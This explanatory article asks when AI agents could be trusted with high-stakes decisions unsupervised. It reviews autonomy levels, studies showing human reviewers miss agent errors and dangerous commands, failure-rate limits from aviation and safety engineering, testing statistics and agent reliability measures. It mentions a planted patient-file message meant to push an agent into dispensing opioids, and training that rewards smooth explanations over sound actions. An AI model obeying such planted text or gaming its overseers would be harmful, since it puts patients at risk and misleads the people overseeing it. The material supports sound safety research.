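# When an AI system could be trusted to make high-stakes decisions without supervision

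## What it means for an AI system to decide without supervision

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions through tools such as files, databases, web pages and payment services to reach a goal. A chatbot that only returns answers is not an agent. Most current agents choose each step using a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to produce text in reply. An agent works unsupervised when no one approves its actions before they take effect or watches closely enough to stop them in time. Whether people should let it work that way on decisions that could seriously hurt someone depends on how often and how badly it fails, and on how much protection a human checker would actually have provided.

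### How an agent works

An AI agent runs in a loop. Ordinary software gives the model the goal, the standing instructions and any relevant records as text. The model's output names a tool, such as one that searches a table or sends a message, and the values to give it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and passes it all back to the model, which produces the next action. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or when a limit set by the developer stops it.

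*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by how much of this loop the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between paths a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses which function to run and with what values, and at the fourth, it decides whether the loop continues and with which step. At the highest level, the model writes new code and the system runs it.

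In a hypothetical network of clinics, an agent decides 1,000 prescription renewals a day. It reads each patient's record, looks up recent blood results and other medicines, and then renews the prescription, refuses it or passes the case to a doctor. The people responsible for the agent will accept at most one serious error in 10,000 decisions, which is their tolerable failure rate. That allows one serious error every ten days on average, or about 36 a year.

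### Grades of supervision

A pharmacist in the invented clinics could approve every renewal before it goes out, watch the list as renewals go out and interrupt when something looks wrong, or audit a sample the following week. Or nobody could check at all. An audit helps the next patient, because it can expose a fault in the agent's instructions, but it comes after the current patient has the tablets. An agent that people only audit is therefore already unsupervised at the moment of decision. Watching also protects only when there is time to interrupt, which there isn't when a payment clears in a second.

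Engineers have graded automation in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation, and cites the SAE levels of driving automation as a scale that became a basis for regulation. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), each named after the role left to the user. That paper illustrates the levels with a single request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States, and an agent whose model, tools and computer are the same at every level.

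A user acting as an *operator* plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on demand. A *collaborator* drafts the plan and splits the tasks with the agent, and can take over the agent's share at any time. A *consultant* gives advice and asks for changes while the agent plans and does the work. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a login screen, or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

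Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, because only the user's role changes as autonomy increases. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. So greater capability alone does not determine how much supervision to remove.

The scale ignores the consequences of an agent's decisions, which matter in high-stakes work. An agent that sorts holiday photographs and one that renews prescriptions can both be observer-level. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, which proposes scoring an agent by inspecting the code that runs it, considers impact as well as oversight. The levels also don't specify a failure rate. Feng and colleagues partly address this with an "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent with no help and class it as observer-level if its success rate reaches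 a threshold T. If it falls short, they add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it reaches T. Feng and colleagues don't set a value for T, although the choice is critical in medicine and payments.

The approver level also depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential enough to need approval, a difficulty that Feng and colleagues list among their open questions. If the agent misclassifies a dangerous action as routine, the action goes ahead unsupervised, whatever level the designers intended.

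### High stakes, trust and trustworthiness

A decision is high-stakes when an error in it would cause serious harm or when no one could undo the result. The number of people affected also matters. The AI developer Anthropic combined all three factors in a scale from 0 to 10 when it graded sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A 0 is a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, a 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code.

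A decision about supervision needs to consider each component separately, although a single number is convenient for counting incidents. An audit soon after the decision may be enough protection if people can reverse an error, but if they can't, something has to stop the action beforehand. It is easy to underestimate how many people a software error can affect, because every copy of an agent has the same defects. A pharmacist who misremembers a dosing rule endangers her own patients, but a false rule in the hypothetical renewal agent would affect every patient it applies to, in every clinic, on the same day.

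The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the trusted party. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* adds that trust involves some vulnerability to that party. People can trust a system that isn't trustworthy or distrust one that is, and their trust in AI systems can grow through habit alone. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users, one of whom described examining the AI's work at first and then handing the task over once it seemed to be doing well. A run of good results is some evidence of trustworthiness, but a short run of easy cases gives little evidence about rare, severe errors. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that people are more likely to misplace their trust in a system when it is wrong if it is right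 most of the time.

Whether an agent *could be trusted*, then, is a question about its trustworthiness, which evidence can help answer. The relevant evidence includes the agent's average success and its reliability, meaning how consistently and predictably it performs and how limited the harm is when it fails.

### Why evidence from one field may not carry over

It is hard to show that an agent is trustworthy in one field, and harder to show it across several, because success means something different in each. In programming, a test can show within seconds that code fails. In the invented clinics, harm from a wrong renewal might appear only after weeks, and a doctor might attribute it to the illness. A lender who wrongly refuses a loan may never find out, because nobody observes whether the applicant would have repaid.

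Settings also differ in how much harm errors do and in whether the harm comes from acting, refusing or both. Renewing a harmful drug is dangerous, but so is refusing a drug that prevents seizures, so refusal is not a safe default in medicine. A coding agent that declines to delete a database usually only delays its owner's work. An agent tuned for caution in one setting may therefore be reckless in another, even if it behaves the same way.

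Even within a single field, the difficulty of checking varies widely. Dissanayake and colleagues gave people six short tasks in one programming language, and the share who found and fixed a hidden defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Feng and colleagues are similarly cautious in proposing autonomy certificates, documents in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, and a change to either could invalidate it. Evidence from software work can raise expectations of an agent in a pharmacy, but it cannot replace a failure rate measured there.

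### How well people check

Much of the case for keeping a person in charge depends on that person noticing errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares 41 policy documents on oversight with research on how people use automated advice. It concludes that the great majority of the evidence shows people failing to provide the protection the policies rely on. People defer to automated systems even when other evidence contradicts the output, which psychologists call automation bias, and when they do overrule an algorithm, the algorithm was often right.

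The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows the same weakness with agents. Thirty-six participants asked a coding agent for small Python functions. The code was correct, failed a visible check, or contained a silent error, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Although the instructions had warned that the check covered only basic functions, participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors. When participants missed an error and rated their confidence, 79% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, so confidence did little to help identify missed errors. Time was a better guide, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the errors they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

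Programming skill helped people resolve the silent errors, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners resolved about 17% of the errors and advanced programmers 57%, though these percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

In larger-scale data from Anthropic, human reviewers did worse. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Because most commands are harmless, that rate doesn't show how well people catch dangerous ones, so the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated classifier, a separate model that screens each action, stopped 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

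Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and the testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own to protect. The company's data also include a counterexample, in which users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval. People seem to look more carefully at a plan they can compare with their own goals than at one more command in a long series.

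If an agent makes serious errors at a rate *p* and a reviewer catches a fraction *c* of them, errors get through at the rate *p*(1 − *c*). Suppose the hypothetical renewal agent makes one serious error in 1,000 decisions when left alone. To reduce that to one in 10,000, the pharmacist must catch nine errors out of ten. A reviewer with the 39% catch rate of the Python study would let through about six errors per 10,000 decisions, and one who matched Anthropic's testers would let through nearly nine. Pharmacists may do far better than either group, but someone would have to measure their catch rate. Checking every renewal at two minutes a case would also take more than 33 hours of work a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents outpace their reviewers and reviewers approve by reflex.

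### The dispute over full autonomy

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". According to the paper, agents need supervision because they can take irreversible actions, and no test before release can list every sequence of actions a flexible system might take. But the supervisor then faces a fast stream of plans, tool calls and intermediate results, and repeated requests for approval wear down their attention. Over months, the supervisor also stops practising the task and loses the skill to judge it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, since the operator is least prepared just when help is most needed. The paper also describes a feedback loop in which developers train agents on user approval and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, so training can favour smooth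 explanations over sound actions.

The paper only reviews existing research, including an observational study of doctors who lost skill after using AI in colonoscopy, early brain-recording work on people who write essays with a language model, and reports from developers who find reviewing an agent's work stultifying. Together these sources make the decline plausible, but they don't measure how far overseers of agents decline over months. The drop within Anthropic's sessions may be fatigue that goes away after a night's sleep.

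Some evidence, however, suggests that people supervise better with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises usage data in which experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. In the Python study, detection of silent errors rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. The 2026 paper responds to the objection that people will adapt by arguing that authorising a plan while it runs is harder than judging a page of search results, and that agents are changing faster than habits can. It also rejects two other solutions, arguing that better explanations still need an attentive reader, and that the hope that well-aligned systems will need no overseer depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

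Mitchell and colleagues, including two of the same authors, took a firmer position in 2025, arguing that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which they defined as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed the values that agents affect, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and found that risks to people grow as users cede control. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people exposed the error by comparing separate warning systems. They drew on published research and product descriptions, so they identify kinds of harm but do not estimate how often they occur.

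One objection to relying on human checks is that they fail too, sometimes more often than machine checks. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent alone would have avoided. The objection is a strong one against anyone who counts a signature as a safeguard. Green similarly argues that nominal oversight gives false security and lets vendors and officials escape blame for harm.

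Weak human review does not mean that the agent is safe enough alone. The hypothetical agent in the arithmetic above exceeds its limit with weak review, and by more with none. Despite its figures, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Weak review is a reason to improve the review or narrow what the agent may do, and removing it is justified only if the agent's failure rate is low enough.

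### What the agent must do in the person's place

Besides catching mistakes, human supervisors bring context and expertise, and adapt when requirements change or something unexpected happens (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). Without a supervisor, the agent has to do all of this itself, which requires four abilities.

The agent needs to reason under ambiguity. If a record in the invented clinics lists two different doses of one drug, the agent must work out which is current or recognise that it cannot tell and pass the case on. It needs to detect its own errors, including those that trigger no warning, such as a renewal that looks correct but relies on last year's kidney test. It needs durable memory, so that if it is told in January to stop renewing a certain sedative, it still follows that instruction in June. It also needs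 to stay stable in an open environment, which contains people, software and events that its developer does not control and could not list in advance. For example, the laboratory database may go down halfway through a case, or a message in a patient's file may contain text written to make the agent hand out opioids.

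## How low the failure rate must be, and how much testing can show it

Tests of these four abilities can show little about whether the agent can be trusted until someone decides how often it may fail. The limit used so far for the invented clinics, one serious error in 10,000 renewals, is an assumption. Engineers in aviation and industrial safety use a set procedure to choose such limits, and the limit determines how much testing a system needs.

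### From a list of errors to a limit

The procedure begins with a list of the ways a system could fail. Engineers grade each failure by the harm it would do, then give each grade a maximum frequency, which falls steeply as the harm grows. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a scale of this kind for large passenger aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits, each an average per flight hour:

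| Grade of failure | Effect on passengers | Highest frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last limit comes from dividing a larger allowance among possible failures, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains. If the goal is less than one accident in 10 million hours, and about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each failure may occur at most once in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to *Validation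 of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Besides a favourable calculation, the FAA requires that no single failure can lead to a catastrophe and that engineers justify the assumptions and data behind their numbers.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that depend on electronics or software, starts from the risk without protection. In an example from the standard's publisher, IEC (2022), an unprotected hazard would kill someone about once in ten years. A safety function that makes the accident 80 times rarer reduces that to about once in 800 years. Engineers compare the result with the tolerable risk, which IEC defines as the risk people accept in a given context based on society's current values. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 1 function makes the accident 10 to 100 times rarer, and each further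 level multiplies that range by ten, so a SIL 4 function makes it 10,000 to 100,000 times rarer.

The choice of unit can make the same limit look strict or lax. A summary by the electronics maker PR electronics gives one SIL scale in failures per demand, for functions that rarely have to act, and another in failures per hour, for functions that act often. One failure in 10,000 demands is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. But the hypothetical renewal agent makes about 42 decisions an hour, so the same limit allows about 0.004 serious errors an hour, about 400 times the maximum for SIL 1. Whoever sets a limit should therefore also work out how many people the errors it allows would harm in a year.

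The clinics' own list might include, in order of severity, an unnecessary blood test, a week without a non-urgent drug, a hospital admission and a death. Their managers could allow the first once in 100 renewals, the second once in 1,000 and serious errors of every kind once in 10,000, with a separate limit of one in a million for fatal errors. At 1,000 renewals a day, the limit on fatal errors would still allow a death about every two years and nine months.

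### An absolute limit or the human standard

Instead of setting an absolute limit, the clinics could require the agent to do no worse than the people who do the work now, though either standard can be misleading.

An absolute limit can keep out a system that would reduce harm. If the clinics' pharmacists made one serious error in 2,000 renewals, an agent that made one in 5,000 would fail the limit, yet it would spare about 110 patients a year from a serious error. *The Enemy of Good*, from the US research organisation RAND, estimated this kind of harm for highly automated vehicles. It found no scenario in which waiting for large safety gains saved lives in the long term, and in some scenarios waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Waiting did as well as earlier deployment only if vehicles improved quickly without widespread use, which RAND considered implausible.

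The human standard is often unknown. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, cites an estimate that official US figures miss 25% of road injuries and 60% of crashes. The standard also changes over time. Road deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Self-driving car companies and human drivers also report crashes under different rules, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* found that researchers must make time-consuming adjustments before comparing the two. The comparison would be even harder for the clinics, because harm from a wrong renewal can go unrecognised.

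An average can also be too low a bar. Alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal US crashes, so a car that only matched the average driver could be more dangerous than a sober driver. An agent could also cause the same total harm as the pharmacists but concentrate it on one group. With one false rule about kidney disease, for example, it would repeatedly harm patients who have that disease. The clinics would do better to hold the agent to the pharmacists' overall failure rate and also set absolute limits for deaths and for each vulnerable group.

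### How many clean decisions a limit requires

Suppose the agent makes a serious error with probability *p* on each decision, independently of the others. The chance that one decision is free of serious error is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* in a row are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester chooses *n* so that an agent exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

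The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost −*p*. So *n* is about 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

One error during the test raises the requirement. The tester now needs an agent at the limit to have only a 5% chance of making no errors or one, which means solving e^(−*np*)(1 + *np*) = 0.05. The solution is *np* ≈ 4.7. For the hypothetical agent, at 1,000 renewals a day, the requirements are:

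| Limit | Clean decisions needed | Time needed | Decisions needed if one is a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 8.2 years | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years | 4.7 billion |

The 95% describes the test, not the agent, and means that an agent whose failure rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. Testers also have to fix the plan in advance. If they intend to stop after 30,000 decisions without an error, but to continue to 47,000 if there is a single error, an agent at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing to nearly 8%.

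The test also fails many agents that meet the limit. An agent with a true rate of one in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 decisions without a serious error. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a true rate of about one in 585,000. A test that allows a few errors fails fewer good agents, but it needs more cases.

All of this assumes that someone recognises the errors. A pharmacist would need 1,000 hours to judge 30,000 renewals at two minutes each. If she caught only 39% of the serious errors, as participants did in the Python study, she would have to review about 77,000 decisions without finding a serious error, rather than 30,000, to support the same conclusion, because she would count most of the errors as successes.

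### Where testing runs out

The last rows of the table show why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper for NASA, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

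Butler and Finelli then considered whether repairs could reduce the testing time. In reliability growth modelling, engineers plot how the failure rate falls as they fix each bug and extrapolate the trend. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to less than 0.1% after six. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause any. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system, where almost 12 times as much total testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times longer.

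Redundancy doesn't get around this, because engineers would have to show that the redundant parts fail independently. If three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, then two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testing can't confirm a joint failure rate that low either. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

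Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a failure-free test record shows about future reliability. For an observer with no earlier evidence, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. After 30,000 renewals without a serious error, the invented agent would have a 50% chance of completing the next 30,000 without one, and a 75% chance of completing the next 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers did build an ultra-reliable system, the engineers would not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.

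These arguments concern rates far below one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" only for rates below one failure in 10 million hours, and testing can establish more modest rates. Littlewood and Strigini report that UK nuclear guidelines of the time never let engineers assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The clinics' general limit is therefore about as strict as the strictest claim that industry allowed for software alone, and their limit for deaths is a hundred times stricter.

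Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 1.3 years of testing to show that it meets their one-in-a-billion target. A renewal agent partly shares this advantage, since many copies could work through 3 million stored cases in days. But at 1,000 cases a day, those records would go back more than eight years, to drugs and guidelines that doctors may no longer use, and someone would have to establish the right answer to each case.

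Kalra and Paddock did the corresponding calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more than that, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars were actually 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing that they are safer would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. To show that the cars cause no more reported injuries than human drivers do, the fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months.

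By the same formula, the human standard can take longer to test than an absolute limit. If the clinics' pharmacists made one serious error in 10,000 renewals and the agent made 20% fewer, proving it better would take about 1.2 million renewals, or 3.4 years. A clean run at the absolute limit would take 30 days.

### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and a Bayesian calculation can take that knowledge into account. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as results come in. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, earlier evidence has the same effect as a number of decisions made without a fatal error before the test. To claim a rate of one fatal error in a million after 30,000 test decisions, the assessor would need earlier evidence equivalent to another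 2.97 million such decisions. About 99% of the confidence would then rest on what the assessor believed before the test.

A developer's track record won't provide that much. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has produced *n* successful systems in *n* attempts, an assessor with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, there is still a one in 12 chance that the eleventh system won't succeed.

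To avoid assuming too much, conservative Bayesian methods have the assessor commit to one statement she can defend, then use the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with it. Suppose she is 80% sure before testing that the renewal agent makes at most one serious error in 100,000 decisions. In the worst case, the other 20% of her belief is that the error rate is just above the limit of one in 10,000. About 17,000 decisions without a serious error would then make her 95% sure that the agent meets the limit, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If she is 80% sure only that the agent meets the limit itself, then in the worst case its error rate is either exactly at the limit or just above it. An error-free test cannot distinguish the two, so she stays 80% sure however long the test runs. The method therefore reduces testing only for someone with good grounds to believe that the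 agent's error rate is well below the limit.

A system's design can change which part has to be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini advise engineers to put safety-critical functions in simple, separate parts, and Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that reliability analysis is feasible only if engineers design the system for it. The clinics could add a short, fixed program that blocks every renewal above a maximum dose. If the agent attempts such a renewal once in 10,000 decisions, and assessors see a 1% chance that the blocking program contains any fault, they can put the chance of an overdose at no more than one in a million per decision. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* sets out this kind of reasoning, in which the system's structure lets assessors calculate the risk by simple arithmetic. But the result is a degree of belief, and if the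 program does have a fault, patients could face the full risk of one in 10,000. The program also stops only errors that someone can write down as a rule, so a dose within the maximum but wrong for the patient would get through.

Aviation regulators rely on design evidence too. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive tests of complex systems may be impossible and accepts "development assurance" instead, in which engineers check that the requirements are complete and that the design meets them. The worse the consequences of failure, the more rigorous the checks must be. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that these practices fall far short of proving that a system meets the required failure rates. Development assurance is also harder to apply to a language model, because training produces the model's behaviour and there is no written design for an inspector to compare with the requirements.

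Simulation lets testers concentrate on dangerous cases, and Kalra and Paddock include it among the methods that should supplement road tests. Suppose that one renewal in 100 involves a risky combination of drugs and that nearly all serious errors occur in those cases. The agent can then get one in 100 of them wrong and stay within its limit, so 300 clean simulated cases would provide as much evidence as 30,000 ordinary ones. But this works only if the testers already know where the errors occur. Mechanical engineers can often test a part by overloading it, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails on obscure combinations of events. A simulator built around known dangers is unlikely to reveal combinations the testers haven't thought of.

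### Why the rule is weaker for AI

The rule of three assumes that test cases resemble live ones, that each decision is an independent trial, and that the agent stays the same, none of which is safe to assume of an AI agent.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a test predicts reliability only if its cases are statistically representative of real use, and that engineers cannot apply a result from one environment to another. Suppose 5% of live renewals are of a kind missing from the test, perhaps because the clinics have begun to treat children. An error rate of one in 500 among those patients would use up the agent's whole error allowance, even if it made no other errors. Messages written to mislead the agent are a worse problem, because an attacker who finds one that works will send it again, so their frequency in old records is a poor guide to their frequency in future.

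Running ten copies of a model on the same 3,000 cases produces 30,000 decisions but far fewer than 30,000 independent trials, because the copies tend to fail on the same cases. Even separately written programs share failures to some extent, since an input that defeats one is probably hard for the others. The same problem arises when one AI system checks another. Shared faults also concentrate harm in time. One serious error every ten days gives about the same average as 360 on a single day once a decade, but a 30-day test has less than a 1% chance of including that day. A limit on the average frequency of errors therefore needs to be paired with a limit on how many people one fault can affect before someone stops the agent.

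Updating a system weakens the evidence already gathered about it. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that engineers can gain confidence in the repair only by running the system for a long time without failure. Changes made after a system entered service were the primary cause of 20% of the 34 control-system incidents that IEC cites from a British study. A new model, a reworded instruction or a different database tool can all change an agent's decisions, sometimes in cases unlike the one its developers meant to fix. Repeating the old test cases would reveal some of these changes, but developers who have seen those cases may have adjusted the agent to pass them. Strictly, the count of decisions made without failure restarts at zero after each update. If the clinics' supplier replaced the model every six months, each version would make about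 180,000 renewals. A perfect record over that period could show that the rate was at most one death in 60,000 renewals, but not that it met the limit of one in a million.

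## Measuring whether an agent behaves the same way each time

The clinics allow the agent at most one serious error in 10,000 renewals. This limit doesn't cover whether the agent fails on the same kinds of record every time or on different ones from day to day. When nobody checks the decisions, that pattern determines whether the clinics can protect patients from the failures.

### What an average success rate leaves out

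Suppose two versions of the hypothetical renewal agent each handle 1,000 renewals a day and get 90% right, which is far too few for the clinics but keeps the arithmetic simple. The steady version always fails on the 10% of records that belong to patients who take blood thinners, and always succeeds on the rest. The erratic version has a one in ten chance of failing on any record. Once the clinics notice the steady version's weakness, they can send renewals for patients on blood thinners to a pharmacist and leave the other 900 to the agent. With the erratic version, a pharmacist would have to check all 1,000 to find about 100 errors.

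Repeated runs tell the two versions apart. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent try, then over *k* tries:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

chance of succeeding every time = *p*ᵏ

Researchers call the chance of succeeding at least once in k tries pass@k, and the chance of succeeding every time pass^k. With five tries on any one record, the erratic version has a pass@k of 99.999% but a pass^k of only 59%. The steady version gets the same result on a given record every time, so both figures are 90% across the clinics' records. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep whichever program passes the tests, while pass^k matters to a patient who needs five renewals in a row.

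Erratic behaviour also weakens testing. If an agent mishandles a record one time in five, a single run on that record has an 80% chance of missing the error. Testers would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) call an agent's work "augmentation" if a person reviews the output before it takes effect, and "automation" if the output is final. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. They attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, which are far from reliable, to human review. But the distinction holds only if the reviewer catches the errors, and most reviewers in the Python study did not.

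### Four dimensions and twelve measures

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents, because nobody can list all the requests and conditions an open-ended agent will meet, and because an agent can reach the right result unsafely. The definition fits the renewal agent better, since the clinics know roughly which requests will arrive. For agents in general, Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring behaviour along four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other safety-critical industries. Each of their twelve measures runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

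| Dimension | Measure | What testers compare or count |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure on repeated runs of one task |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How often each type of action occurs in each run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in each run |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and tool calls in each run |
| Robustness | Faults | Success with and without tool failures |
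| Robustness | Environment | Success before and after changes to data formats or tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Wording | Success with original and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and confidence on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Each stated confidence and its outcome |
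| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | Severity of the violations that occur |

To measure outcome consistency, testers run each task several times and score it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five failures in five runs also score 1, so a high score doesn't mean the agent is right.

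Testing an erratic agent on only a few runs makes it look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at each task on every run should score 0, but it would average 0.2 over five runs and 0.33 over three, because the results on some tasks would nearly all match by luck.

An early preprint of the paper miscalculated outcome consistency. Its formula overstated the variation between runs, so every task with mixed results scored 0, whether the agent succeeded in three runs out of five or four. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported a range of 30% to 75% based on that preprint. The corrected scores replace that range.

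Each of the three robustness measures is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 81% when testers reword its instructions scores 0.9.

To measure calibration, testers sort the decisions into groups by stated confidence. In each group they find the gap between average confidence and actual success, then weight it by the group's share of all decisions:

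calibration = 1 − Σ (share of decisions in group) × |success rate − average confidence|

Suppose the renewal agent reports 95% confidence on 800 decisions and gets 90% of them right, and reports 60% confidence on the other 200 and gets 50% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10. Weighted by each group's share of the decisions, they add up to 0.06, so the score is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94.

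Discrimination comes from pairing every success with every failure:

discrimination = pairs in which the success had the higher confidence ÷ all pairs

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent can score perfectly on one measure and no better than chance on the other. If the erratic version reported 90% confidence on every renewal, its calibration would be perfect, but its confidence would not show which 100 renewals were wrong, so the clinics could not use it to decide which cases to pass to a doctor. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and confidence that fails to separate right decisions from wrong ones. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

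The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm the violations do:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Here 1 − compliance is the share of tasks with a violation, and 1 − harm score is the average severity of those violations. Only the worst violation in each task is counted, with a severity of 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. An agent with low-severity violations in five of 100 tasks scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.9875. An agent with a low-severity violation in one task and a high-severity violation in another gets the same score, though a clinic would not treat the two agents as equals.

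The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. But the safety score is also an average and can hide them too, as the example shows. They also intended the measures to be independent of accuracy, but the Brier score isn't fully independent of it. An agent that always claimed complete certainty would have a Brier score equal to its accuracy.

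### How 15 models scored

The study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

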